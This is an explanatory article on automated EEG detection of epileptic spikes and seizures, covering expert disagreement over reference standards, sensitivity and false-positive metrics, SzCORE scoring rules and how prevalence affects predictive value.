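# Automated detection of epileptic spikes and seizures in clinical practice: sensitivity, false alarms and clinician trust

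## What do spike and seizure detectors do, and where are they used?

Epilepsy is a brain disorder marked by a lasting tendency to have unprovoked seizures. About 50 million people have it, according to Wang, Yuan and Jing in *Artificial intelligence in electroencephalography analysis for epilepsy diagnosis and management*. The main laboratory test is the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, usually from electrodes on the scalp. Specialists read it by eye, page by page, looking for seizures and for spikes, the brief, sharp discharges that many people with epilepsy produce between seizures. A recording may last twenty minutes or several weeks, and few people have the training to read one. Detectors are programs that do part of this search by marking places where there may be a spike or seizure.

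### What an EEG shows

A standard scalp EEG uses about 20 electrodes at fixed positions. Each picks up the summed voltage of a large population of nerve cells in the cortex beneath it, about 10 to 100 microvolts at the scalp. The recording appears on screen as a stack of wavy lines, which clinicians usually read 10 to 15 seconds at a time (Moutonnet, White and colleagues, 2024, *Clinical translation of machine learning algorithms for seizure detection in scalp electroencephalography*). In a relaxed adult with closed eyes, a regular rhythm of 8 to 12 waves per second appears over the back of the head and fades when the eyes open. Sleep produces other normal shapes, some of them pointed. Much of the trace comes from outside the brain. A blink can reach hundreds of microvolts, jaw muscles add fast, high-voltage activity, and the heartbeat sometimes leaves a regular row of small peaks that look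 like spikes.

A true spike is a pointed peak lasting 20 to 70 milliseconds. A slightly blunter one, lasting 70 to 200 milliseconds, has the name sharp wave, but it carries much the same meaning and "spike" often covers both. Alcala‐Zermeno, Katyal and colleagues (2025), in *Seminar in Epileptology*, set out six criteria from the International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology for telling a spike from its imitators:

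- it has a sharp shape with two or three phases;
- it is longer or shorter than the waves around it;
- it rises and falls at different speeds;
- a slow wave follows it;
- it disrupts the background activity;
- its spread of voltage over the scalp makes sense for a source inside the brain.

The federation asks that a discharge meet at least four of the six criteria. If it meets only four, it should also appear at least four times in a routine recording before a reader trusts it.

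A seizure in the EEG lasts longer than a spike and usually changes over time. The American Clinical Neurophysiology Society defines an electrographic seizure as either a run of discharges averaging more than 2.5 per second for at least 10 seconds, or any pattern that clearly evolves and lasts at least 10 seconds. Evolution means two successive changes in frequency, shape or location. For example, a rhythm might begin at one electrode over the left temple, spread to its neighbour and then reach a third. The patient may convulse, stare or show no outward signs. Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues acknowledge that the ten-second limit is arbitrary, and experts often disagree about how to classify patterns on either side of it.

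### What a spike can and cannot settle

People whose EEG shows a spike after a first seizure have a more than 60 percent risk of another seizure within ten years. Spikes also occur in people who have never had a seizure. Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues put the prevalence in this group at 0.93 percent in adults, 2.45 percent in children and 5.96 percent in the elderly, but add that misread normal variants may have inflated these figures. About 30 percent of children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder who have never had a seizure have spikes. Spikes over the front of the temporal lobe are associated with epilepsy in 90 to 95 percent of cases, compared with about half for spikes over the occipital lobe.

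A recording without spikes also does not rule out epilepsy. The first routine EEG detects spikes in 29 to 55 percent of people with epilepsy, and repeat recordings raise the yield to roughly 90 percent. Wang and colleagues put the yield of a 24-hour recording at 70 to 80 percent. Spikes are intermittent and appear more readily in sleep, which a short daytime test may not include. Some never register at the scalp, because at least 10 square centimetres of cortex must generally fire together before a scalp electrode detects the activity.

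Suppose a doctor, based only on an adult patient's account, thinks the probability of epilepsy is 50 percent. If a routine EEG shows spikes in 29 to 55 percent of adults with epilepsy and in 0.93 percent of those without, then a spike raises the probability to 97 or 98 percent. A recording without spikes lowers it only to between 31 and 42 percent. If the patient's account instead suggests a simple faint, with a 1 percent probability of epilepsy, the same spike raises that probability to between 24 and 37 percent, so epilepsy is still the less likely explanation. These figures are rough for real patients, because doctors do not order EEGs on a random sample of healthy people.

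A real spike marked by a detector is evidence of epilepsy, but the diagnosis still depends on the patient's history. If a reader accepts a mark on a harmless wave, the patient can suffer lasting harm. Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues consider mislabelled normal findings more common than missed epilepsy, and a bigger problem because they lead to treatment that may take years to undo.

### Where the recordings come from and who reads them

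A routine EEG takes 20 to 60 minutes. The American Clinical Neurophysiology Society suggests at least 20 minutes and the International League Against Epilepsy at least 30, according to *Optimum recording time of routine electroencephalogram for adults with epilepsy*. A technologist places the electrodes, asks the patient to breathe deeply and quickly for a few minutes, and flashes a strobe light, because both can provoke discharges in some forms of epilepsy. A neurologist or clinical neurophysiologist reads the result afterwards. A recording this short rarely contains a seizure, so the reader mostly looks for spikes.

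An epilepsy monitoring unit (EMU), a hospital ward with video and EEG at designated beds, records patients for days to capture their usual attacks, either to find out whether the attacks are epileptic or to plan surgery. Recommendations on the minimum length are inconsistent, so Timpte, Rosenkötter and colleagues (2023) compared one, two and three days of recording in *Assessing 72 h vs. 24 h of long-term video-EEG monitoring*. The hospital in *Long-Term V-EEG in Epilepsy* records for up to four days. Trained nurses there have the camera feed at their station, a companion stays with the patient and reports attacks, a neurologist is on duty and a neurophysiologist is on call. With that many people around, a detector is most useful for finding seizures that nobody noticed and spikes scattered over several nights.

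In intensive care, many patients are unconscious, and their seizures often have no outward sign. Moutonnet and colleagues cite a study in which 110 of 570 patients on continuous EEG had seizures, and 102 of the 110 had non-convulsive ones. Only EEG reveals such seizures, but hospitals ration it because few people can interpret it. Recordings run for a day or more; the protocol in *Study on the predictive value of early microcirculation perfusion indicators*, a study of patients with sepsis, set a minimum of 72 hours because most seizures in the critically ill appear within that time. The nurses and doctors at the bedside are seldom trained to read the trace, and a neurophysiologist typically reviews it at intervals, often from somewhere else.

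Home recording usually lasts from one to several days, and a neurologist reads it afterwards. It is no longer rare. *How much time is enough?* (Klein, Pang and colleagues, 2021) drew on 3,644 home video-EEGs that one American provider made between March and September 2020. Because the patient walks, eats and sleeps as usual, the trace fills with artifacts from muscle activity and movement, and a loose electrode may stay loose for hours.

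Some electrodes go beneath the skin. To plan epilepsy surgery, surgeons lay strips or grids of electrodes on the cortex or insert electrodes into the brain through small holes in the skull. Epilepsy specialists then read the recordings over days in hospital. These signals are much cleaner than scalp EEG, and detectors trained on them generally do better, so their results do not apply to scalp EEG. Other devices sit under the skin but outside the skull and can record for weeks or months of ordinary life. Nobody could read that much EEG page by page, so software has to pick out stretches for a specialist to check.

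### Inside a detector

Detectors vary a great deal in their workings, but most follow the same sequence, which Moutonnet and colleagues trace through 88 published seizure-detection studies.

The program first cleans the signal. One filter keeps the frequencies of interest, typically about 0.5 to 40 cycles per second, and a narrower one removes mains hum at 50 or 60. Some programs also split the recording into statistically separate sources and subtract those that behave like blinks. Any of these steps can also remove brain activity. Innolitics, a company that republishes regulatory records, reproduces the indications for use of an older version of Persyst, a widely used commercial package. They state that its artefact reduction may alter waveforms that come from the brain, so any interpretation must refer to the original trace.

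The detector then divides the recording into windows. Most seizure detectors use windows shorter than ten seconds, which often overlap. Short windows allow a quick answer, but a one-second window is too short to show how the activity evolves, which readers rely on to recognise many seizures. A human reader can look back at earlier pages for this context. Some neural networks carry information from one window to the next, while other designs add context in a later step.

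The program then scores each window. In the older approach, it calculates chosen features, such as the power in each frequency band or the total up-and-down travel of the trace, and passes them to a classifier trained on examples labelled by experts. Newer detectors feed the signal itself, or a picture of its changing frequencies, to a neural network that learns its own features. Of the 54 deep-learning papers in the review, 43 used convolutional layers, which slide small learned templates along the input. In both approaches, the score is usually a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more closely the window resembles the labelled events. Because convulsions shake the electrodes, a network may learn to recognise the shaking rather than the brain activity.

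The detector marks an event when the score passes a threshold, and the threshold's value is called the operating point. Lowering the threshold finds more true events but also produces more false positives, which are marks where the experts find no event. Raising it does the reverse. Users cannot always adjust the threshold. In two commercial products, encevis and autoSCORE, they cannot change any parameter of the spike detection.

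Finally, the program merges some of the events it has marked and discards others. The winners of a 2020 seizure-detection competition merged events less than 30 seconds apart, rejected merged events whose mean seizure probability was below 82 percent, and dropped anything shorter than 15 seconds. Suppose a seizure pushes the score over the threshold for 9 seconds, the score falls below it for 12 while the patient moves, and then it rises above it again for 11. These rules join the pieces into one 32-second event and keep it if the mean is high enough. They remove an isolated 8-second burst from chewing, but they also remove a real generalised tonic seizure (a stiffening of the body) of 8 seconds, which is the median length for that type. Such rules also delay detection, because the program must wait 15 seconds to confirm that an event lasts that long.

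Spike detectors follow the same steps but use shorter windows, which only need to contain the spike and the slow wave after it. They merge detections across electrodes so that a spike that appears at six electrodes counts only once.

### Marking, clearing and alerting

What an error costs depends on the job the detector has.

Detectors are most often used to mark events for a specialist to review. If the specialist still reads the whole recording, a miss may do no harm because the specialist can find the event anyway, and a false positive takes a few seconds to dismiss. In hybrid reading, the expert judges only the events that the detector has marked. A missed spike is then lost unless the detector catches others like it, and a plausible false positive reaches the expert already labelled as suspicious. Detectors are also used to keep automatic seizure diaries for patients at home. A false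 positive adds a seizure to the count and a miss removes one, and the neurologist may adjust medication based on the total.

A detector could also screen out recordings with no events so that nobody has to read them. The risk in this use comes almost entirely from misses, because if the software passes a recording that contains spikes, the patient gets a normal report and nobody corrects it. A false positive only sends the recording to the expert who would have read it anyway. AutoSCORE comes close to this use, since it gives a probability that a whole recording is abnormal, but its 2025 clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the user to review the EEG regardless. The same requirement applies to every program in the FDA's product category for such software, where all output is "subject to verification by qualified user", as quoted in RegDataLab's *510(k) K243743*.

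Detection is time-sensitive when it is used for live alerts. A miss can leave a patient in non-convulsive status epilepticus, ongoing seizure activity without convulsions that can be fatal, while staff believe the patient is being monitored. A false positive that reaches someone as a live alert is a false alarm, which pulls a nurse or doctor away from other work and may prompt unnecessary treatment. Enough false alarms produce alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to true alerts as well. A correct alert can also come too late to help much. The FDA's 2025 clearance of Ceribell's seizure software warns of delays of up to several minutes between seizure onset and notification. That software notifies staff only when seizures take up a large enough share of the recording, so a single brief seizure may be marked without triggering an alert.

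Four commercial products come up most often:

- **Persyst**, from the Californian company Persyst Development, marks spikes and seizures for a reader; the FDA cleared a version of Persyst 15 in October 2025.
- **encevis**, from the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology, marks spikes and seizures in scalp recordings of adults.
- **autoSCORE**, from the Norwegian company Holberg EEG, marks spikes and other abnormalities and rates the whole recording, but cannot detect seizures.
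- **Ceribell Clarity** marks seizures and sends alerts at the hospital bedside, and Ceribell (2025) announced clearance for patients from pre-term newborns to adults.

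## Who decides what counts as a spike or a seizure?

Testing one of these products requires a list of the true events in each recording. Experts make this list, because no instrument provides one. Electrodes on the surface of the brain could confirm that a wave on the scalp came from an epileptic discharge, but few people who have an EEG have such electrodes. The experts learn to recognise spikes by practising alongside experienced readers, and they often disagree.

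### How far experts agree

In *Interrater Reliability of Experts in Identifying Interictal Epileptiform Discharges in Electroencephalograms*, Jing, Herlopian and colleagues (2020) started with 991 consecutive EEGs from Massachusetts General Hospital whose reports mentioned spikes. Nine experts marked 87,636 possible spikes, with instructions to include doubtful ones. The team grouped waves of similar shape, kept one from each group, and added 660 waves from 60 recordings whose reports mentioned no spikes. Eight experts then independently judged whether each of the resulting 13,262 waves was a spike. On average, two experts agreed on 72.4 percent of the waves. They agreed on whether a recording contained any spikes 80.9 percent of the time.

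Some of this agreement is luck, since two readers who tossed coins would agree half the time. The kappa statistic (κ) corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For single waves kappa was 0.487, which is conventionally considered moderate (0.41 to 0.60). This implies that chance alone would have produced about 46 percent agreement, and that the experts achieved about 26 of the remaining 54 percentage points. For whole recordings kappa was 0.694, which is considered substantial (0.61 to 0.80). Versions of kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Studies of EEG readers often use Gwet's version, because the older Cohen's kappa can be misleadingly low when readers agree on nearly everything.

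The experts usually agreed on which recordings contained many spikes, but some consistently marked more spikes than others. Jing and colleagues built a single statistical model from ten measurements of a wave's shape and set a separate cut-off on its output for each expert. The model reproduced the median expert's votes with 80 percent accuracy, leaving about a fifth unexplained, and a separate model for each expert did no better. Much of the disagreement among the eight experts therefore seems to reflect different cut-offs applied to similar judgments of wave shape.

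Disagreement is wider among readers with less training. In *Interictal Epileptiform Discharge Detection in EEG in Different Practice Settings*, Halford, Westover and colleagues (2018) asked 19 academic neurologists and 16 in private practice to mark the spikes in the same 100 minutes of EEG, taken in 30-second segments from 200 patients. One reader marked 6 spikes and another marked 212. Of the 573 places where anyone marked a spike, 364 had only one or two marks, and six readers made about two-thirds of the marks that no one else made. Overall agreement was still 0.81 on Gwet's scale, because a place that 34 of the 35 readers left unmarked counts as near-unanimous agreement. The figure fell quickly when the team left out places that only one reader had marked.

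The academics had more specialist training than the private neurologists, 1.66 years on average against 0.50, and their marks were closer to the group's opinion. This may be partly because most of the group were academics, and similar training produces similar opinions. But the true gap could be larger, because only 8.3 percent of the private neurologists invited took part, and they held more board certifications than those who did not. Half the segments were deliberately difficult, which lowers agreement for everyone.

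Seizures in very ill patients are no easier to identify. In *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns in EEGs* (Jing, Ge and colleagues, 2023), 30 experts from 18 institutions sorted 50,697 ten-second segments into six classes: seizure, four kinds of repetitive pattern that may be harmful, and "other". Two experts chose the same class 52 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. Six choices leave more room for disagreement than a yes or no, but here too most of the variation came from differences in the experts' thresholds.

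The official limit of 2.5 discharges per second for patterns that do not evolve is disputed. According to *Rethinking the electrographical boundaries of status epilepticus*, it works well in people already known to have epilepsy, but in intensive care it excludes slower discharges that also carry a high risk of seizures and brain injury. Agreement among experts is better in some other settings. *Interobserver agreement for neonatal seizure detection using multichannel EEG* reports high agreement among three on long recordings of newborns, though it also cites a kappa of 0.57 for short recordings of newborns and 0.47 for acutely ill older children.

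### Do written criteria help?

The International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology drew up six criteria for a spike to give EEG readers a common threshold. Kural, Duez and colleagues (2020), in *Criteria for defining interictal epileptiform discharges in EEG*, tested them on sharp waves from 100 patients, 54 with epilepsy and 46 with non-epileptic attacks. Every diagnosis had been established from video recordings of the patient's usual attacks. Seven raters classified the waves in separate rounds, once by their ordinary judgement and once by scoring each criterion. Without the criteria, the majority verdict was correct for 92 percent of patients. It was correct for 91 percent when a spike had to meet at least four criteria, and for 88 percent when it had to meet at least five.

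The criteria changed the kind of errors experts made but did not improve their overall accuracy. When five criteria were required, the raters accepted only 2 of the 46 harmless waves as spikes but missed 10 of the 54 true spikes. This is reasonable if a mistaken diagnosis of epilepsy does more harm than a missed spike. Kural, Tankisi and colleagues (2020), in *Optimized set of criteria for defining interictal epileptiform EEG discharges*, later cut the list to three: a pointed shape, a slow wave afterwards, and a spread of voltage that fits a source in the brain. These gave 97 percent specificity and 89 percent sensitivity.

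A larger and harder test found no clear benefit from using the criteria. In *Utility of the IFCN criteria for identifying interictal epileptiform discharges by experts*, Yuan, Katyal and colleagues (2025) had nine experts rate 200 possible spikes twice, at least 30 days apart, without telling them that the waves were the same. In the second round, the experts ticked off the criteria before deciding. Agreement was 0.48 in the first round and 0.47 in the second, and accuracy went from 86.3 to 84.3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All nine already knew the criteria, so they may have used them silently in the first round, or in the second they may have decided first and ticked the boxes to match. The criteria also require judgement, and agreement on them ranged from 0.27 for whether a wave's duration differs from the background to 0.58 for whether a slow wave follows.

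Yuan and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the number of criteria ticked had alone determined what counted as a spike. Requiring five criteria raised agreement to 0.59 but cut sensitivity to 44.8 percent. Requiring all six raised agreement to 0.78 but cut sensitivity to 15.2 percent. High agreement is weak evidence that readers are right, because they can agree almost all the time by calling very few things spikes.

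### Four reference standards

The easiest reference standard to obtain is a report that the hospital has already written. *Real-world evaluation of an automated EEG spike detection software in a tertiary centre* (Cook, Auwal and colleagues, 2026) used this standard for 484 routine EEGs in Liverpool. Because it needed no extra experts, the study could include ordinary patients instead of a selection rich in spikes. However, the software is then judged against one reader's threshold. Some real spikes that it finds count as false positives if the reader is strict, and its measured sensitivity falls if a lenient reader has marked harmless waves as spikes and the software ignores them.

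In Liverpool, a physiologist writes the first report on a recording and a senior clinician writes the final one. The physiologists reported spikes in 62 recordings; the seniors rejected nine of these and added none. Persyst 15's output was the same in both comparisons, but its sensitivity at the default setting was 75.8 percent against the physiologists' reports and 81.1 percent against the seniors'. Kappa between the two sets of reports was 0.91, but the seniors had seen the physiologists' reports before writing their own, so this figure overstates how much independent readers would agree.

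A majority vote evens out differences between readers' thresholds. *Moving the field forward*, a review of spike detection, reports that the FDA requires three readers, while Yuan and colleagues cite research that found about seven to be the best compromise between accuracy and effort. A vote of eight to seven counts the same as a unanimous one, so a detector can be marked wrong about a wave even when seven of 15 experts would agree with it. More often the bias favours the detector, because consensus favours visually obvious spikes, as Cook and colleagues point out. Detectors and experts also have to be scored against the same standard. The 30 experts in the intensive-care study agreed with the majority 65 percent of the time but with one another only 52 percent, so a detector scored against the majority has an easier task than an expert scored against a colleague.

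A vote can also depend on the software being tested. Cook and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Mubeen and colleagues compared two detectors. The experts looked again at events that the software had marked as spikes but they had not, and added the ones they now accepted to the standard. This can correct oversights, but experts may also be inclined to accept a plausible mark when shown one, which would make the software look more accurate than it is.

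In pairwise comparison, each reader serves in turn as the standard for every other, so no single reader is treated as correct. If Anna marks 100 spikes and Ben marks 40 of the same waves and no others, Ben's sensitivity against Anna is 40 percent, and Anna has 60 false positives against Ben. Both may be competent, yet disagreement like this makes everyone's scores look poor, so a score makes sense only when compared with those of other readers. If those readers disagree widely, a mediocre detector will seem as good as a human reader.

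Diagnosis from video-EEG is the most independent standard, since it depends on the patient's recorded attacks and not on anyone's opinion of the spikes. But it classifies the patient rather than each wave, and people with epilepsy can have harmless sharp waves too. In patients with epilepsy, Kural and colleagues therefore used only waves that matched the recorded seizure. McLaren, Jing and colleagues (2022), in *Journal Club*, point out that the standard also excludes people from studies if they never need video-EEG, have no attack during monitoring or have inconclusive results.

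The remaining cases are often clear-cut. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, first-round agreement was 0.62 on the 100 waves from the video-EEG patients and 0.34 on the other 100, which the team had drawn evenly from waves that few, some or most experts accept. The video-EEG cases are probably easier for a detector too. The choice of cases can also bias results against a detector. *Accurate identification of EEG recordings with interictal epileptiform discharges* tested three detectors against video-EEG diagnoses, but every recording contained sharp waves, including those of the patients without epilepsy, which makes specificity look worse than it would be in ordinary patients. McLaren's and Yuan's groups both recommend combining expert consensus with evidence from the patient's seizures.

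### The statistical Turing test

It is unfair to expect software to agree with every expert when experts disagree with each other. Scheuer, Bagic and Wilson (2017), in *Spike Detection*, therefore proposed a "statistical Turing test", which software passes if it disagrees with experts no more than they disagree with each other. Three readers and the Persyst 13 software marked spikes in 40 prolonged EEGs, 35 with spikes and 5 without. The team calculated sensitivity and false-positive rates for every pair of readers and for each reader paired with the software, and found the software no worse than the readers.

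Cook and colleagues report that the software had a sensitivity of 43.9 percent, with 1.65 false positives per minute. Its sensitivity was 68 percent for spikes that all three readers had marked. The software could miss more than half of a reader's spikes and still pass, which shows how little the readers agreed with one another. Unmatched marks on a borderline wave and on a blink also count equally as false positives, although a colleague would find only the first understandable.

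Westover, Halford and Bianchi (2017), in *What it should mean for an algorithm to pass a statistical Turing test*, accepted the principle but denied that Persyst 13 had passed. They had tried the software informally and were impressed. Their objections concerned the test:

- Forty patients are too few, when a human expert trains on perhaps 500 to 1,000 EEGs.
- The recordings came from an epilepsy monitoring unit, and the team had chosen the ones with spikes for having at least one an hour.
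- With only three readers, the test becomes easy if those three happen to agree poorly.
- The readers were technicians, not the physicians who write final reports.
- Persyst's own team chose the recordings, hired the readers and did the analysis, and outsiders cannot repeat it because the data are private.
- The algorithm is a trade secret, which makes rigorous testing more important.

The objection to technicians is hard to settle. Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists*, compared the two professions on 1,528 recordings and found 97 percent agreement on seizures and status epilepticus. But the recordings lasted only 20 minutes, so the two presumably agreed mostly that a recording contained no seizure, and we can infer little from this about their agreement on single spikes.

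The worry about the choice of readers and recordings has better support. When Halford and colleagues ran Persyst 13 on their 200 segments, it produced more false positives at its default setting than any of the 35 neurologists. They judged the false-positive rate unacceptable at the more sensitive setting that Scheuer's team had used. A much stricter setting brought the rate within the range of many of the neurologists, but Halford's team doubted that users would know to choose it. Fifty of the segments were picked because they contained harmless waves that mislead inexperienced readers, so this test disadvantaged the software as much as Scheuer's had favored it. Persyst's *Spike Detection* page still cites Scheuer's 2017 result. *Seizure Detection*, a later paper from Scheuer's group, reports that Persyst 14 passed the same kind of test for seizures, again with three experts.

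Westover and colleagues wanted software to be tested on a public database of at least 1,000 randomly chosen patients from more than one laboratory, whose recordings had not been used to develop it. At least seven physicians with formal training, themselves tested for reliability, would score each recording. In their view, a reader convinced only of the software's sensitivity could skip recordings without marks and check the marks in the rest, while a reader convinced only of its low false-positive rate could accept the marks but would have to read every unmarked recording. They thought software that passed the full test could replace experts in finding spikes altogether. That last conclusion goes too far, because software that learns from experts can learn their shared mistakes, which a test of agreement would not reveal.

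### Leaving out disputed cases

Testers can also drop the recordings that divide the experts. In *Expert-Level Detection of Epilepsy Markers in EEG on Short and Long Timescales*, Li, Goldenholz and colleagues did this in one external test of SpikeNet2, a neural network that detects spikes. Up to 14 experts had judged each of 100 EEGs. A recording counted as positive if at least 75 percent of them saw spikes (11 or more when all 14 voted) and as negative if none did. This left 65 recordings, 25 positive and 40 negative.

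SpikeNet2 separated these almost perfectly. It did less well on a second external set, though the two sets differ in more than their treatment of disputed cases. Excluding disputed recordings can raise the measured accuracy. Suppose a detector classifies all 65 clear recordings correctly but matches the majority on only half of the 35 disputed ones. Its accuracy is 100 percent without the disputed recordings and 82.5 percent with them. A hospital cannot exclude those 35 patients, because each of them needs a report. Yuan and colleagues point out that stricter cut-offs for consensus improve the computed performance but may make it less applicable to clinical practice.

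Westover and Halford proposed a standard for test sets in 2017 and later helped write the SpikeNet2 paper, but none of that paper's three test sets meets the standard. The largest, with 1,000 EEGs, came from a single hospital group, and its whole-recording labels came from clinical reports. The other two each had fewer than 200 recordings.

It is reasonable to exclude disputed cases, since marking a detector wrong makes little sense when experts disagree on the answer, but testers can also keep these cases and score them differently. For single waves, Li and colleagues also compared SpikeNet2's probabilities with the share of experts who had called each wave a spike. On that measure, a detector makes no error if it gives a probability of 0.4 to a wave that 40 percent of experts accept as a spike.

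## How are sensitivity and false alarms measured?

Once experts have agreed on the events in a recording, a tester compares their list with the detector's marks. Besides false positives (FP), the comparison gives true positives (TP), the listed events that the detector marked; false negatives (FN), the listed events that it missed; and true negatives (TN), the recordings or pieces of recording that both the experts and the detector left unmarked. The common measures combine these counts:

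- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)
- False positives per 24 hours = 24 × FP / hours recorded

Machine-learning papers call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision". F1 is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower value. Many papers use "false alarm" for any false positive, even in recordings that nobody was watching live.

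Suppose a patient has six seizures during 72 hours in an epilepsy monitoring unit. A detector finds five of them and produces 18 false positives. Its sensitivity is 5/6, or 83 percent. Five of its 23 detections are real seizures, so its PPV is 22 percent. Sensitivity and PPV together give an F1 of 0.34. The false-positive rate is 6 per 24 hours.

Specificity is harder to calculate, because nobody can count the seizures that the patient did not have. Testers usually divide the recording into seconds instead. About 258,840 seconds lie outside the seizures and the detector wrongly marks 540 of them, so its specificity is 99.8 percent, even though nearly four out of five of its marks are wrong. Accuracy, the share of all seconds classified correctly, is even less useful. A program that never marked anything would reach 99.86 percent on this recording, while the detector reaches 99.77 percent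 at best. *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for common scoring rules, leaves out both specificity and accuracy for this reason.

The same contrast appears in published results. *Montage-guided fusion network for long-term scalp electroencephalography seizure detection* (Yin and Yin, 2026) tested a neural network on 794 hours of EEG from CHB-MIT, a public collection recorded at Boston Children's Hospital. The network had trained on other recordings from the same patients. It found all 65 seizures, and its specificity over four-second segments was 98.4 percent, but it averaged 0.82 false positives per hour, or about 20 per 24 hours. The patient-by-patient results imply roughly 600 false positives, so only about one detection in ten was a seizure.

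### Counting seconds or counting seizures

Scoring by second compares the detector's labels with the reference labels one second at a time. It suits developers because networks learn from short windows and small improvements show up in the score. Event-based scoring treats each seizure as one event that the detector either finds or misses. Clinicians usually want to know how many seizures the patient had and how many the detector missed, and only event-based scoring gives those counts.

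When sensitivity is measured by second, long seizures count more than short ones. Suppose the five seizures that the detector found had lasted 30 seconds each, and the one it missed had lasted ten minutes. Sensitivity by event would still be 83 percent, but sensitivity by second would be at most 20 percent, because the missed seizure would account for 600 of the 750 seizure seconds.

Ziyabari, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Objective evaluation metrics for automatic classification of EEG events*, measured how much the choice of scoring method matters. They ran five detectors on recordings from 50 patients at Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia and scored the same output in several ways. When any overlap with a seizure counted as a detection, one detector had 31 percent sensitivity and 7 false positives per 24 hours. When each short slice of time counted separately, it had 10 percent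 sensitivity and 126 false positives per 24 hours. A second detector's sensitivity instead rose from 39 to 65 percent, apparently because it caught the longer seizures. The first detector had the best F1 of the five under overlap scoring and the worst under slice scoring.

The detectors are old, but newer ones show similar gaps. *RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026) audited four detectors on public recordings. One of them, a network called SeizureTransformer, had an F1 of 0.62 when scored by event and 0.46 when scored by second.

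Ziyabari and colleagues also proposed a compromise that weights every seizure equally but gives the detector credit only for the share of each seizure it marked. This gave the first detector a sensitivity of 12 percent. Partial credit makes sense when the length of a seizure matters, such as when doctors estimate how much of an hour a patient spent seizing. For a simple count of seizures, it penalises a detector for not marking the full length of each one, which the clinician may not need.

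Spike detection involves a similar choice on a smaller scale. A tester can score one-second windows, single spikes or whole recordings, and a detector that does well on one may do poorly on another. To score single spikes, the tester must also decide how close in time the detector's mark must be to the expert's. There is no common tolerance, according to Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for automated detection of interictal epileptiform discharges*. If each mark may match only one spike, a single mark that covers two neighbouring spikes counts as one detection and one miss.

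Ma and colleagues also recommend choosing a unit for the false-positive rate that suits the recording. For a 20-minute routine EEG, the number of false marks per recording is easiest to interpret. For a day-long home recording, a rate per hour and the total review time are more useful, and in intensive care, false alarms per patient per day matter more.

### The SzCORE rules

Even two teams that both score by event can disagree about what counts as one event and what counts as finding it. SzCORE fixes these choices for seizures:

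- Any overlap between a mark and a seizure counts as a detection, however short.
- A mark also counts if it falls within 30 seconds before the seizure's onset or 60 seconds after its end.
- Events less than 90 seconds apart become one event.
- Events longer than 5 minutes become several events of at most 5 minutes each.
- The tester calculates the scores for each patient and then averages them over patients.

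The tolerance exists because experts often disagree about when a seizure starts and stops, but it also makes chance hits more likely. If a program placed 150 half-minute marks a day at random, it would hit about 14 percent of one-minute seizures without the tolerance and about 27 percent with it, before any merging. At 6 marks a day, it would hit about 1 percent even with the tolerance, so chance hits matter only for detectors that make many marks.

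Merging can change the false-positive rate severalfold. In the 72-hour example, suppose the 18 false positives came in six bursts of three, with less than 90 seconds between marks in a burst. Under the SzCORE rules, they count as six. The rate drops from 6 to 2 per 24 hours, PPV rises from 22 to 45 percent and F1 rises from 0.34 to 0.59, although the detector's output is the same. Merging is reasonable if a reader would dismiss each burst at a glance, but less so if every mark sets off its own alarm.

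The rules also change the number of true seizures. Mohammadi and Zarei found that merging and splitting turned 469 annotated seizures in the Temple University test set into 340 events, but 198 in CHB-MIT into 200. Splitting gives very long seizures extra weight. The missed ten-minute seizure described above becomes two missed events, so sensitivity falls from 83 percent (5 of 6) to 71 percent (5 of 7). Splitting also limits the penalty for marking everything, since a day-long mark becomes only 288 events.

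Averaging over patients matters most when a few patients have many seizures. Suppose a detector finds 18 of one patient's 20 seizures and misses the only seizure of another. Pooling the seizures gives a sensitivity of 86 percent, while averaging the two patients gives 45 percent. The pooled figure is the share of all seizures that the detector finds, and the average is closer to what a new patient can expect. Mohammadi and Zarei pooled their counts, so they warn that their results are not directly comparable with those of the SzCORE challenge, a competition that averaged over patients.

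Averaging scores across patients also requires deciding what to do when a patient's score is undefined. If a detector marks nothing in a patient, PPV is zero divided by zero. In the report on the challenge, *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2026) set it to zero. The 2024 SzCORE paper seems to have handled such patients differently. For one detector on a small dataset, it reports an average sensitivity of 32.9 percent, PPV of 62.5 percent and F1 of 59.3 percent. If all three averages covered the same patients, the average F1 could not exceed 43 percent. Most likely, some of the averages left out patients in whom the detector marked nothing, which would make the detector look better than it was.

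Dan and colleagues call their choice of parameters "somewhat arbitrary if pragmatic" and expect some users to adapt them. The rules suit a reader who will look at the surrounding minutes of EEG anyway, but they are too generous for a live alert, because a mark that begins 50 seconds after a seizure ends still counts as a detection.

### The same detector in different patients

PPV falls as the condition becomes rarer, for the same reason that a spike means less in a patient who probably just fainted. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives the relation from Bayes' theorem:

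PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Take a detector that labels whole recordings as containing spikes or not, with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. Out of 1,000 recordings, it would give these results:

| Recordings with spikes | Correctly labelled positive | Wrongly labelled positive | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
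| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The detector would need a specificity of about 99.8 percent to keep a PPV of 90 percent when only 2 percent of recordings contain spikes. Negative results become more reliable as spikes become rarer: the share that are wrong falls from 10 percent when half the recordings contain spikes to about 0.2 percent when 2 percent do. The detector still misses one in ten of the recordings that contain spikes.

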